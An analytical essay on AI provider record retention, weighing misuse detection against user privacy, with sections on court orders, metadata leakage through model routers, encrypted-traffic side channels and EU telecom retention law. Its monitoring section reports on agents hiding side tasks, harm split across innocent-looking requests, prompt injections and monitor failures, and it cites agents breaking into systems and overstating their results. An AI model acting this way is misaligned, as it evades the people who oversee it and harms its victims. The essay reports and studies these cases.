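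The content of a single exchange doesn't always reveal misuse. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic says neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any single exchange, so a real-time check of one message would have had little to catch. But most of the accounts belonged to reseller networks, which Anthropic says it often disrupts with its general checks for account abuse. An operator could find these accounts from metadata, but could not tell from it what was wrong with the apps.

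Stolen credentials raise a different problem because the account is real but the user isn't its owner. An *API key* is the password that a customer's software uses to call a model. Anthropic describes criminals who attacked other organisations for about three weeks with a key taken from one of their victims, and a lone activist who used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political groups. Metadata may reveal the theft if a key is suddenly used from a new address or runs up an unusual bill, and the owner can often see these signs too. But Anthropic doesn't say how either operation was detected, and both used stolen keys for weeks. Account data alone would also have pointed to the victim, not the thief. The content would have shown that whoever held the key was breaking into other people's systems.

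### Requests that are harmful on their face

Real-time checks work best when a request is harmful on its own. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware. In May 2026, a classifier for biological risks blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned for a military institute, would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to study how it could spread more easily and escape the immune system. A billing address would not have revealed any of this, and the classifier could block the request without storing a copy.

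The investigation that followed used evidence beyond the blocked request. Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform's customers normally reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. The platform's developers had other accounts without that protection, where they called the scientists customers and discussed how Anthropic's checks affected them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and the scientists continued to use Claude through zero-retention partners. Of the published cases, this one probably gives the most direct support for storing the content of zero-retention customers.

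Real-time checks also work poorly when the same request could serve medicine or a weapon. One reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier didn't block it because the application explicitly focused on weakening the virus. Two projects on venoms and toxins also went ahead with little interference, which Anthropic says was by design because its classifier targets known weapons.

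Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such fields, and that safe access requires identity checks and retained data. The first claim is easier to accept than the second. Even a reviewer who can read the whole grant application faces the ambiguity that the classifier couldn't resolve. Anthropic banned the researchers in the two toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, which is identified from account data and network addresses.

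### Agents that act outside their instructions

An AI *agent* carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line, and it can do damage without a malicious user. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. Agents can do far worse, as when OpenAI's internal agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Metadata is weak evidence in such cases because an agent can use the same number of tokens, at the same price, whether it manages files carefully or destroys them.

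Monitors work better when they judge what the agent is doing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. Some transcripts contained a harmful goal divided among requests that each looked harmless. In others, a tool had returned text containing a malicious instruction, which is called a *prompt injection*. The scores measure how well a monitor separated harmful transcripts from harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on divided harm and 0.99 on injections, while monitors that judged the content of the incoming messages scored only 0.52 on injections.

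An alarm counts toward those scores even if it comes after the damage. So Pramod and colleagues also marked a window in each harmful transcript, from when the agent first committed to something harmful until it carried out the final goal. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, decides to send it at message 25, and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68, so an alarm at message 71 is too late. The typical window was ten messages long for divided harm and two for injections. When the harm was divided, all the monitors did poorly at raising their first alarm inside the window. A language model wrote the agents' replies and the tools' responses in many of these transcripts, and the team expects monitoring to be harder in the real world.

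An agent's software often resends the whole history with each request, so a real-time check can read the entire run while it's still in memory, without an archive. Stored content becomes important when the harm extends over separate runs or accounts.

Even then, more text doesn't necessarily make a better monitor. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and others (2026) in which an agent pursued a hidden side task across several changes to a program. Monitors that only had access to more of the history failed, but one that kept a running record of suspicious signs succeeded. An operator could keep such a record as a derived signal without keeping the code itself.

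### How the published cases came to light

Companies are mostly vague about which record exposed each operation. Anthropic describes nine influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It found two of them through outside tips, one from researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group and one from OpenAI. It credits "internal detections" for two more and its own investigations for the other five. An internal detection could mean a classifier, a strange payment pattern or a search of stored conversations.

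Anthropic is equally vague about most of its weapons cases. In one case, a user was building software to plan attacks on air defences, and Anthropic says metadata and flagged content together linked that user to Chinese research institutions. This explains how the company identified the user, but it may have noticed the problem some other way.

OpenAI's reports have the same gap. OpenAI placed one group in mainland China because its members wrote in simplified Chinese characters (content) and kept Chinese business hours (metadata), although they claimed to work for a Hong Kong company. In another case, OpenAI (2025) linked users who were developing malware to Russian-speaking criminal groups after seeing them post about their activities on Telegram. Those posts were neither request content nor usage metadata. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), members of an influence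 operation asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how they tried to keep the operation secure. That content was clearly valuable evidence, but OpenAI might already have been watching the accounts.

### The case for a retained window

Anthropic's 30-day rule allows *cross-request detection*, which means analyzing many requests together, over time or across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of one request, hoping that one will work. It also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion.

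Detecting these examples requires different records. For the repeated variations, an operator might need only the classifier's labels. An account with 300 blocked requests in an hour, all marked "weapons", stands out even if no one kept the text. Labels help less against an espionage campaign if the classifier flagged none of the individual steps.

Storing content also lets an operator search past requests, which is the best reason to keep it. A real-time check can find only what its makers knew to look for at the time, so better classifiers would not remove the need for stored content. If a tip arrives three weeks later, or an analyst recognises a new pattern, the operator can search earlier traffic only if it kept that traffic. Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian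 science, but some could have had military uses.

A long window doesn't guarantee a timely response, though. Anthropic describes extortionists who used one stolen token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An operator that analyses stored prompts overnight can explain a theft like that but not prevent it. A long window is better suited to slower projects, such as that of a bird flu researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

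One objection is that real-time checks already catch much of the misuse that matters. OpenAI still offers ZDR on its most advanced models, which suggests that it believes it can manage without a general archive. Outsiders cannot easily test which company is right, because neither has published the miss rates of its real-time checks on actual traffic.

Another objection is that attackers can go elsewhere, including to open-weight models on their own machines, where no provider keeps content or metadata. A consultant used Claude to design a mass phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, and the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic's ban on the account stopped the design work but not the surveillance. Attackers also combine services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that the company was increasingly finding people who appeared to use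 several companies' models, which leaves each company with a record of only part of their activity.

This objection is weaker than it sounds, because people with alternatives evidently still want the leading models. The operator of the chikungunya platform went to some trouble to get back to Claude, and the bird flu researcher made do with old, weak versions of it. Monitoring the leading models therefore has some effect, even if it can't reach everything.

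The lack of numbers weakens the case for storage more. As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have published how many cases it found only because it had stored content. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, but it sorted the activity by attack technique, not by the type of record that revealed it. The 30-day search comes closest to a useful figure, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 35 efforts its other checks had already found.

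The September cases also do not test Anthropic's new rule. All but one, a distillation campaign, involved models the rule does not cover, and Anthropic already kept most customers' content on those models by default. The cases show what an investigator can do with ordinary retention, but they provide much less evidence of what Anthropic gains by extending it to the banks and hospitals that used to have ZDR.

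### 50,000 flags for 45 real attacks

Suppose a platform answers 50 million requests a day, as in the storage example, and 50 of them are malicious. Its classifier catches 90 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. These figures are invented and fairly generous to the classifier.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 50 | 45 |
| Harmless | 49,999,950 | about 50,000 |

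Of the 50,045 flags, 45 are real, or about 0.09 percent. A reviewer would open roughly 1,100 flagged requests to find one attack. At five minutes each, reviewing a day's flags would take about 4,200 hours, a full working day for more than 500 people. For half the flags to be real, the classifier could make only 45 false alarms in 50 million requests, or about one in 1.1 million.

Benchmarks can hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that real-world misuse is rare, but they measured how many attacks a monitor catches when it is allowed to flag up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, that limit would allow up to 100,000 false alarms daily.

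Counting flags by account makes malicious accounts much easier to find, and the operator could do it without keeping any prompts. Suppose five accounts send the 50 malicious requests, ten each, and a million ordinary accounts send everything else, about 50 each. If false alarms fell at random, the chance that even one ordinary account got at least five flags in a day would be about 1 in 500. All five malicious accounts would almost certainly get that many.

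However, false alarms aren't random. A security company that tests its clients' networks may trigger the classifier all day, and so may a toxicology laboratory. Both would appear at the top of the list alongside the attackers, with the same labels.

Reviewers often need context to judge a request. A request to scan a network for weaknesses looks legitimate if it follows a signed contract from the network's owner, but suspicious if it follows a list of stolen passwords. A system that stores only flagged prompts may already have discarded those earlier messages. An operator that stores everything can provide them, but nearly all the conversations its reviewers open will belong to people who did nothing wrong.

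### Finding out afterwards what went wrong

After an incident, a few flagged prompts are unlikely to be enough for an investigator to find the cause. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that companies that develop and deploy agents store complete records of inputs and outputs by default, for both the model and the software around it. These records would cover the prompts, the web pages and files the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and the results its tools returned.

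Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for content with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a malicious email make the assistant disclose private information. Public advisories described what the flaw allowed. Ezell and colleagues argue that to establish why the assistant obeyed the email, investigators would need the email itself, the prompts the software built from it, the model's reasoning, the final output, and documents about Microsoft's defences. Investigators could learn little from metadata beyond when the assistant ran and which version was running.

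Records of what the model wrote aren't sufficient either. During the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, according to Anthropic. An investigator who read only the model's reports would have overestimated the damage. The tool results would have corrected the mistake.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for a default period, citing Anthropic's 30 days as an example. The company could extend that period if an investigation required it. They would allow longer storage for agents in riskier settings, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions. Incident reports could contain redacted logs, and only investigators could see the full versions. Some of what investigators need to rerun an incident, such as the exact model version and the settings that control randomness, isn't sensitive.

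They also accept that a full investigation may be impossible under ZDR and suggest strict limits on who can have it. However, privacy law and confidentiality agreements may prevent a company from keeping certain logs.

These recommendations allow someone other than the compute operator to hold the logs. If an insurer's agent deletes the wrong files, the insurer has good reason to help the investigators and could keep the records itself. That arrangement fails when the customer is the suspect, because the customer could delete the evidence.

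## What each kind of record exposes about users

The complete logs that Ezell and colleagues want for incident investigators would be just as readable to a thief or an opposing lawyer. The usual argument for keeping only metadata is mostly right about the danger of stored text, but it wrongly assumes that a log without text is harmless.

### An open database

In January 2025, the cloud-security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz's researchers found it "within minutes" of starting to look. The database held a large volume of chat history, and anyone who opened it could control it as well as read it.

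Wiz didn't show that anyone else had accessed the database. But any operator could leave a database without a password, and the damage depends mostly on what it holds. A company can replace a leaked access key the same day, but a leak of the oncologist's letter from the earlier example would permanently expose Dubois's diagnosis.

### Court orders in New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI didn't say that it would. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if the user had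 requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a ZDR agreement. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the Edu plan for universities. It had no effect on ZDR traffic, because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve. If the insurance software had used OpenAI's API on default terms that summer, OpenAI would have kept the summary of Dubois's diagnosis for months, whatever the insurer had promised the patient.

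OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement with the publishers. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI continued to hold earlier data, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to preserve the output of certain agreed accounts. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the stored data.

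The publishers also wanted to read some chats. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million conversations with personal details removed, fewer than the publishers wanted. In October 2025, OpenAI tried to narrow the offer to conversations that matched search terms for the publishers' works. On 7 November, Wang ordered it to hand over the full sample under a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and how they may use it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Wang found OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk given that order.

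ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. By then Wang had also ordered OpenAI to give the same chats to the plaintiffs in a related class action, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025).

The sample came from tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI stores in the ordinary course of business, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026), so ordinary storage was enough to expose them even without the preservation order. If "tens of billions" means 20 billion, the sample is one conversation in a thousand.

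Removing personal details was contentious too. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* that in January 2026 Wang called the volume of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and remove less. Removing more from a chat makes it less useful as evidence, so users can't count on a court to favour the more private version.

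In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting chat logs and hiding its tools for searching them, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported. The court had still not ruled on the main copyright question at the start of November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

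The sanctions request may be the most instructive part for operators. An operator that deletes chats after a lawsuit has begun can be accused over the deletion itself, a problem it doesn't face if it never stored them.

### Police demands

Forbes reported in October 2025 on what it described as the first known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Federal agents were investigating a child-abuse website, and a suspect had shared some ChatGPT prompts with an undercover agent. The agents used those prompts to ask OpenAI for the user's identity, account data and other conversations.

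OpenAI reported receiving 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and handing over information on 132 accounts. Those figures are two years old and cover only one company, so they are a poor guide to the present. Government requests probably affected far fewer people then than the copyright case later did, though the consequences for each person could be much worse.

In the US, police generally need a warrant from a judge to obtain content, while a subpoena can be enough for basic account data. A company that keeps only metadata therefore still holds the records that police can demand more easily.

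Content can also reach the police without any demand. When a user seems to be planning to harm others, OpenAI sends the conversation to a small team of reviewers. The team may alert the police to an imminent threat of serious physical harm, according to a policy that Techdirt quoted. At the time, OpenAI wasn't referring cases of self-harm to the police.

### Contractors who read chats

Leaked documents and prompts show that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'*). The contractors may see a whole conversation, but they don't see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

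Hiding the username gives modest protection if the text itself identifies the writer. The letter about Dubois would still contain a name, a hospital and probably a date of birth unless software removed all three. That letter would be less exposed to this programme, because OpenAI says it doesn't train on business customers' data by default.

The contractors' work is quality control, unrelated to catching criminals. A company may start an archive for one purpose and later find other uses for it, each of which adds readers. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

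### Whether people ask less

People may not ask a question if they expect somebody to keep a record of it. The best measurements of this effect come from search engines. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) compared Google searches for selected terms in the US and its 40 largest trading partners before and after the June 2013 disclosures about US surveillance. After the disclosures, people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

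That evidence concerns government spying and a search box, so it doesn't show how many questions a 30-day log would deter at a hospital. People can hold back only if they know about a log, and those who don't know lose privacy without the chance to be careful. Someone who works with the ChatGPT prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

### What a log discloses with the text removed

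Many companies send their AI requests through a *gateway*, software that passes each request to one of several models and records the cost. Some gateways include a *router*, which reads the request and sends it to a cheap model or an expensive one. The gateway can then discard the text and keep the model's name. Under the earlier test, a model name is plain metadata when the customer picks the model but not when a router does, because the router's choice changes with the text.

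Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, measured how much routing metadata reveals about sensitive requests. Chen ran about 1.7 million real requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations through three openly available routers. Two of them, RouteLLM and notdiamond-0001, choose between a strong model and a weak one, and the third labels the request by subject. Chen set the first two to send half of all non-sensitive requests to the strong model, then checked whether sensitive requests were split differently.

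Length could distort the comparison, since a log usually contains token counts anyway and sensitive requests may be shorter or longer than others. Chen therefore sorted requests into ten bands by length and calculated:

gap = p − (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w₁₀q₁₀)

Here p is the share of requests on a sensitive topic, such as medicine, that reached the strong model. For medical requests, each w is the share in one length band, and each q is the share of non-sensitive requests in that band that reached the strong model. RouteLLM sent 19 percent of medical requests to the strong model, against about 52 percent of non-sensitive requests of similar length, a gap of 33 percentage points. When Chen counted each distinct prompt once, the gap was 31 points.

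On prompts Chen hadn't seen in earlier tests, RouteLLM also sent requests involving harassment or self-harm to the strong model 19 points less often than comparable requests. It sent sexual requests there 10 points more often. The other router sent all four kinds to the strong model less often, although its gap for self-harm on new prompts was too small to distinguish from zero. So an observer would need to know how a particular router behaves before inferring anything from where it sends requests.

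A single routing choice reveals little about a user, but a series of them can reveal more. Chen tested whether a simulated snoop could distinguish people who often asked medical questions from people who never did, given only how many of each person's first 20 requests had gone to the strong model. The snoop ranked a random frequent medical asker above a random person from the other group 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using message length alone, it did so 54 percent of the time. With the router that labels subjects, the figure was 92 percent, which Chen considers an upper estimate.

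A score of 0.71 is far too low to support a diagnosis. In one of Chen's test groups, 185 people often asked about medicine and 2,891 never did, and the snoop scored 0.72. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a cut-off that caught half of the 185 would also catch about 600 of those who never asked. An employer who used a list made this way to find sick employees would be wrong about most of the people on it, and those errors would themselves cause harm.

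The medical results are also the least certain in the study. A language model classified which requests were medical, and its score of 0.71 fell short of the 0.75 accuracy standard Chen had set in advance. Chen calls all the medical findings exploratory. The simulated snoop also had an advantage because it learned from users whose interests Chen had already labelled. Chen didn't test any company's hosted router, and the makers of notdiamond-0001 said they hadn't actively developed that model for several years.

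The study has stronger evidence on who can see such logs. Chen surveyed the documentation of eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms. At least six can keep a record of each request that omits the content but names the model and can be linked to the caller. Two of them, OpenRouter and LiteLLM, do this by default. In an organisation that uses OpenRouter, every member can see the model, cost and timing of every other member's requests. If the claims handler's employer used OpenRouter with a router, her colleagues could see her pattern of requests without special access.

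Giving managers a monthly summary instead of the itemised log protects employees less than it seems to. The finance department may see only totals, and the snoop in the main test also had only a total. In a separate comparison, itemised logs raised the score by only 0.02.

None of this applies if an application always calls the same model, as the insurance software does. A log entry recording 3,620 tokens sent to that model shows that m.okafor was working at 09:14 but reveals little about the letter.

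### Listening to encrypted traffic

Much finer-grained metadata can reveal much more. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft studied what someone watching a network connection could learn without breaking its encryption. AI services usually send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or the pause before it.

For the paper "Whisper Leak", researchers asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering, using 100 phrasings, each repeated 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and recorded the encrypted traffic. They then trained software to recognise the money-laundering conversations and tested it on phrasings it hadn't seen. For 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation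 in 10,000 was about money laundering.

The "no false alarms" claim needs caution, as McDonald and Bar Or say of their projections in general. Even if the software wrongly flagged none of the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce two or three false alarms, compared with at most one real target. McDonald and Bar Or also tested only one topic. But they used single questions, and an eavesdropper who followed somebody for weeks might do better.

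A billing log doesn't contain the sizes and timings that Whisper Leak relies on. The sample record has one timestamp and an output count of 380 tokens. If the service sent that reply one token at a time, an eavesdropper would have up to 380 sizes and the pauses between them. Whisper Leak therefore gives little reason to stop keeping billing records, but it is a good argument against letting a network owner, or a data-centre landlord with access to the cables, assume that encryption makes detailed traffic records harmless.

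Services can make the pattern harder to detect. After the disclosure, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random text of varying length to each piece. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the attack's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. McDonald and Bar Or still think the added text probably removes the practical risk from current techniques. Sending several tokens together and inserting fake pieces also helped, but no method gave complete protection.

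### The comparison with telephone records

Telephone records show how revealing usage metadata can be when one field, the phone number contacted, holds most of the information. For *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016) had 823 volunteers install an app that collected records of about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, but not their content. The researchers could match many of the numbers to people and businesses through public listings.

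One volunteer had spoken to a cardiology practice, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart-monitoring device, and the researchers inferred that this person had an irregular heartbeat. Another had made frequent calls to a gun dealer that advertised a particular type of rifle, and long calls to a manufacturer of such rifles. Guessing that this person owned one required no special software.

The EU's highest court has likewise held that telephone and internet traffic data can allow very precise conclusions about people's private lives. But AI usage metadata usually has no equivalent of the number called, which made the volunteers' records so revealing. A patient calls different numbers to reach a cardiologist and a pharmacy, but chatbot questions about either go to the same service. Each record in an ordinary AI usage log is therefore probably less revealing than one on a phone bill.

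That advantage disappears when something else in the log reveals the subject of a request, as a phone number can reveal the subject of a call. A router's subject label does this, and so does a tool name such as "search_patient_records". The name of the application can be enough. A compute operator that serves an addiction-counselling app knows something about every user whose identifier the app passes on, even if it never keeps a message.

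### A breach without any chats

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used the website where API customers manage their accounts. In November 2025 an attacker got into Mixpanel's systems and exported some of the data collected for this purpose. According to OpenAI's notice, the export could include customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. It contained no chats, API requests, usage records, passwords or payment details.

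OpenAI warned its customers to expect phishing, meaning messages that impersonate a trusted company to steal passwords. An attacker who knows that somebody runs an OpenAI account for a particular organisation can make such a message convincing. Customers can guard against this by ignoring suspicious emails and turning on a second login step, but DeepSeek's users had no similar way to protect themselves if an attacker obtained its chat database.

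The Mixpanel incident exposed mostly account data, so it doesn't show what would happen if thieves took years of request logs. Such a theft would probably fall somewhere between the two cases. The thieves could see who used which application and when. In a company that used a router, they could also try Chen's method on everybody at once.

### Making metadata less revealing

An operator can reduce these risks by storing less precise records. The table shows this for the sample log, with the amount of rounding chosen only for illustration.

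| Field | As recorded | Coarser copy |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 2026-11-12T09:14:07Z | 2026-11-12, morning |
| identity | role/ClaimsApp/m.okafor | user 5821 |
| requestMetadata | dubois-appeal | removed |
| inputTokenCount | 3,620 | 3,500 |
| outputTokenCount | 380 | 400 |
| sourceAddress | 203.0.113.24 | 203.0.113.x |

Rounding token counts is useful because exact counts can identify a conversation. Chen declined to publish even tables without text because token counts and router scores could link a row to the original conversation. Someone with a copy of the oncologist's letter could similarly count its tokens and look for a match. If inputs run up to 10,000 tokens and outputs up to 1,000, there are 10 million possible pairs of counts. Rounding inputs to the nearest 500 and outputs to the nearest 100 reduces that to roughly 200.

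Coarser timestamps hide working hours and make it harder to match a request to a known event, such as an email sent a minute later. They also hide useful evidence. In the espionage campaign of 2025, Claude received several requests a second, which a log that recorded only "morning" would not show. The operator could keep exact records for a week or two, while its fraud checks use them, and then keep only the coarser copy. It can calculate billing totals before it rounds anything, so they stay correct. A customer that wants the exact records for longer could keep them in its own storage.

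Replacing the username m.okafor with "user 5821" helps only if the list linking the two is stored elsewhere and controlled by other staff. A separate team could look up the name for a documented reason. But the records would still group that user's requests under one number, and a colleague who knows that Okafor worked late on Tuesday might work out which number is Okafor's. Changing the numbers every month would break up long histories, but it would also make slow misuse harder to follow, and a busy user would still build up a history of 20 requests within the month.

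The same approach could preserve some of the signals used to catch fake accounts. An operator could run each payment card number through a keyed hash, a calculation that gives the same code for the same card but can't practically be reversed without a secret key. Analysts could then tell that 300 accounts shared a card, but they wouldn't see the card's number.

None of these steps hides a router's choices. Chen changed the routing itself so that the router treated medical and other requests of similar length alike. This closed the gap almost completely, but only when every request was correctly labeled as medical or not. With a lightweight classifier, half the gap remained. Even with perfect labels, an eavesdropper who looked at whole histories scored 0.60.

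Another of Chen's defences split every user's requests evenly between the two models by sending each second request to the model that hadn't handled the one before. Every user therefore had the same totals after any even number of requests. But the router still chose the model for each odd-numbered request, and a snoop who looked only at those choices scored 0.73.

A shorter retention window is the more dependable measure, because it limits every kind of inference, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Chen recommends that gateways delete metadata after a finite period by default, but some don't. LiteLLM keeps its spending logs indefinitely unless the customer sets it to delete them. The self-hosted version of Helicone, another gateway, sets a three-month expiry for prompts and replies but none for metadata, so an operator can keep the record of who sent a prompt long after the prompt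 is deleted.

### Records, readers and retention

The periods below are examples from the services and tools described so far. Courts and police can demand any record that still exists.

| Record | What it can disclose | Who may see it | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The question, the files, the answer and anyone named in them | Reviewers, contractors, litigants, police, thieves | Not stored under ZDR; often about 30 days; up to 2 years if Anthropic flags it; longer under a court order |
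| Derived signals | A suspicion or subject, which may be wrong | Safety staff; administrators if the service exports them | Can outlast the content; Anthropic keeps classifier results even under ZDR |
| Account data | Who the customer is and how to reach them | Billing staff, analytics suppliers, police, thieves | Not covered by OpenAI's 30-day limit on abuse logs |
| Usage metadata | Working hours, volume, the application and sometimes the person | Administrators, finance staff, gateway companies; every member on OpenRouter | 90 days in CloudTrail's event history; no automatic deletion in LiteLLM |
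| A router's choice of model | Weak clues to a subject, which add up over many requests | The same people who see usage metadata | As long as the usage metadata |
| Size and timing of encrypted traffic | The likely subject of a single conversation | Internet providers, governments, anyone on the local network | Only as long as somebody chooses to record it |

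## Telecom metadata retention and the Digital Rights Ireland judgment

Phone companies recorded who called whom long before the law required it, because they charged by the call. In 2006 the EU made keeping these records a legal duty and extended it to the internet. The law covered only metadata, but the EU's highest court struck it down in 2014. A government that wanted AI companies to keep records therefore couldn't assume that excluding prompts would make the requirement lawful.

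### The duty to keep traffic records

EU law treats communications as confidential by default. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires member states to prohibit anyone except the users of a phone or internet service from storing their communications, or the traffic data about them, without the users' consent. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out this rule at the start of *Digital Rights Ireland Ltd v Minister for Communications, Marine and Natural Resources* (2014), which struck down the 2006 Data Retention Directive. Carriers may store what they technically need to deliver a message, and governments may make further exceptions by law.

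The Data Retention Directive (2006/24/EC) was a very large exception. It required providers of public phone and internet services to keep six categories of data on every customer so that police could use them to fight serious crime. The last column of the table shows the closest match for each category in the sample AI log.

| Category | For a mobile phone call | Nearest field in the AI log |
|---|---|---|
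| Source | Caller's number, name and address | accountId, identity, sourceAddress |
| Destination | Number called and its owner | modelId, which reveals far less |
| Date, time and duration | Start and end of the call | timestamp, token counts |
| Type | Voice call or text message | None |
| Equipment | Serial numbers of the handset and SIM card | None |
| Location | The mast that the phone used | None (region is where the data centre is) |

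Each member state chose a retention period between six months and two years. According to a summary by the European Parliament, carriers could not use the directive to keep anything that revealed content. This included information people looked up online. An internet provider had to record that a subscriber was connected at 09:14, but not that the subscriber was reading about tumours. By the same logic, a question typed into a chatbot would count as content.

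The US has relied on narrower rules. In 1986 the Federal Communications Commission required phone companies to keep records of toll calls, meaning calls they billed separately, for 18 months. The records included the caller's name, address and number, the number called, and the date, time and length of the call. The rule covered fewer calls as carriers moved to flat-rate plans.

The 1986 Stored Communications Act lets the US government tell a provider to preserve what it already holds on an account while investigators seek a warrant or other order. The provider must comply for 90 days, and a renewed request adds another 90. No judge has to approve the request, and it can cover content as well as metadata. This is close to *targeted preservation*, in which a company keeps the records of a named person or account once it receives an order, instead of keeping everyone's in advance. Targeted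 preservation exposes far fewer people, but it can't recover prompts the company has already deleted.

Australia chose general retention. A 2015 law requires carriers and internet providers to keep a fixed set of metadata for two years and to encrypt it. The law does not require them to keep content or to record the web addresses their customers visit.

### How much the records helped

Police constantly ask for communications records, so they evidently find them useful. That doesn't show that requiring companies to keep records helps police solve more crimes, because companies would have kept many of the same records for billing.

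The European Commission evaluated the directive in 2011, when authorities were making about two million requests a year. About 90 percent of the data they asked for was six months old or less, and about 70 percent was three months old or less, according to *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026). These figures are a good argument against a two-year retention period, though the 90 percent figure somewhat overstates the case because some countries kept data for only six months, so their police couldn't have asked for anything older.

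The Commission acknowledged at the time that many people saw little evidence of the law's value. A 2020 study for the Commission found that police still couldn't give reliable figures for how many cases had depended on such data. Some interviewees described an indirect benefit.

Mildebrath and González Vidal also describe what they call the first academic study of retention's effect on crime, published in 2026. It covered 11 EU countries from 2000 to 2019 and found that crime fell after a country introduced retention, with an effect that began at least a year later and grew over time. Retention appeared to reduce crime through deterrence rather than through more arrests and prosecutions. Other causes must be hard to rule out with so few countries over two decades. If deterrence is the cause, the benefit comes from people believing that records are being kept. A similar belief seems to have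 deterred Americans from some lawful searches after the surveillance disclosures of 2013.

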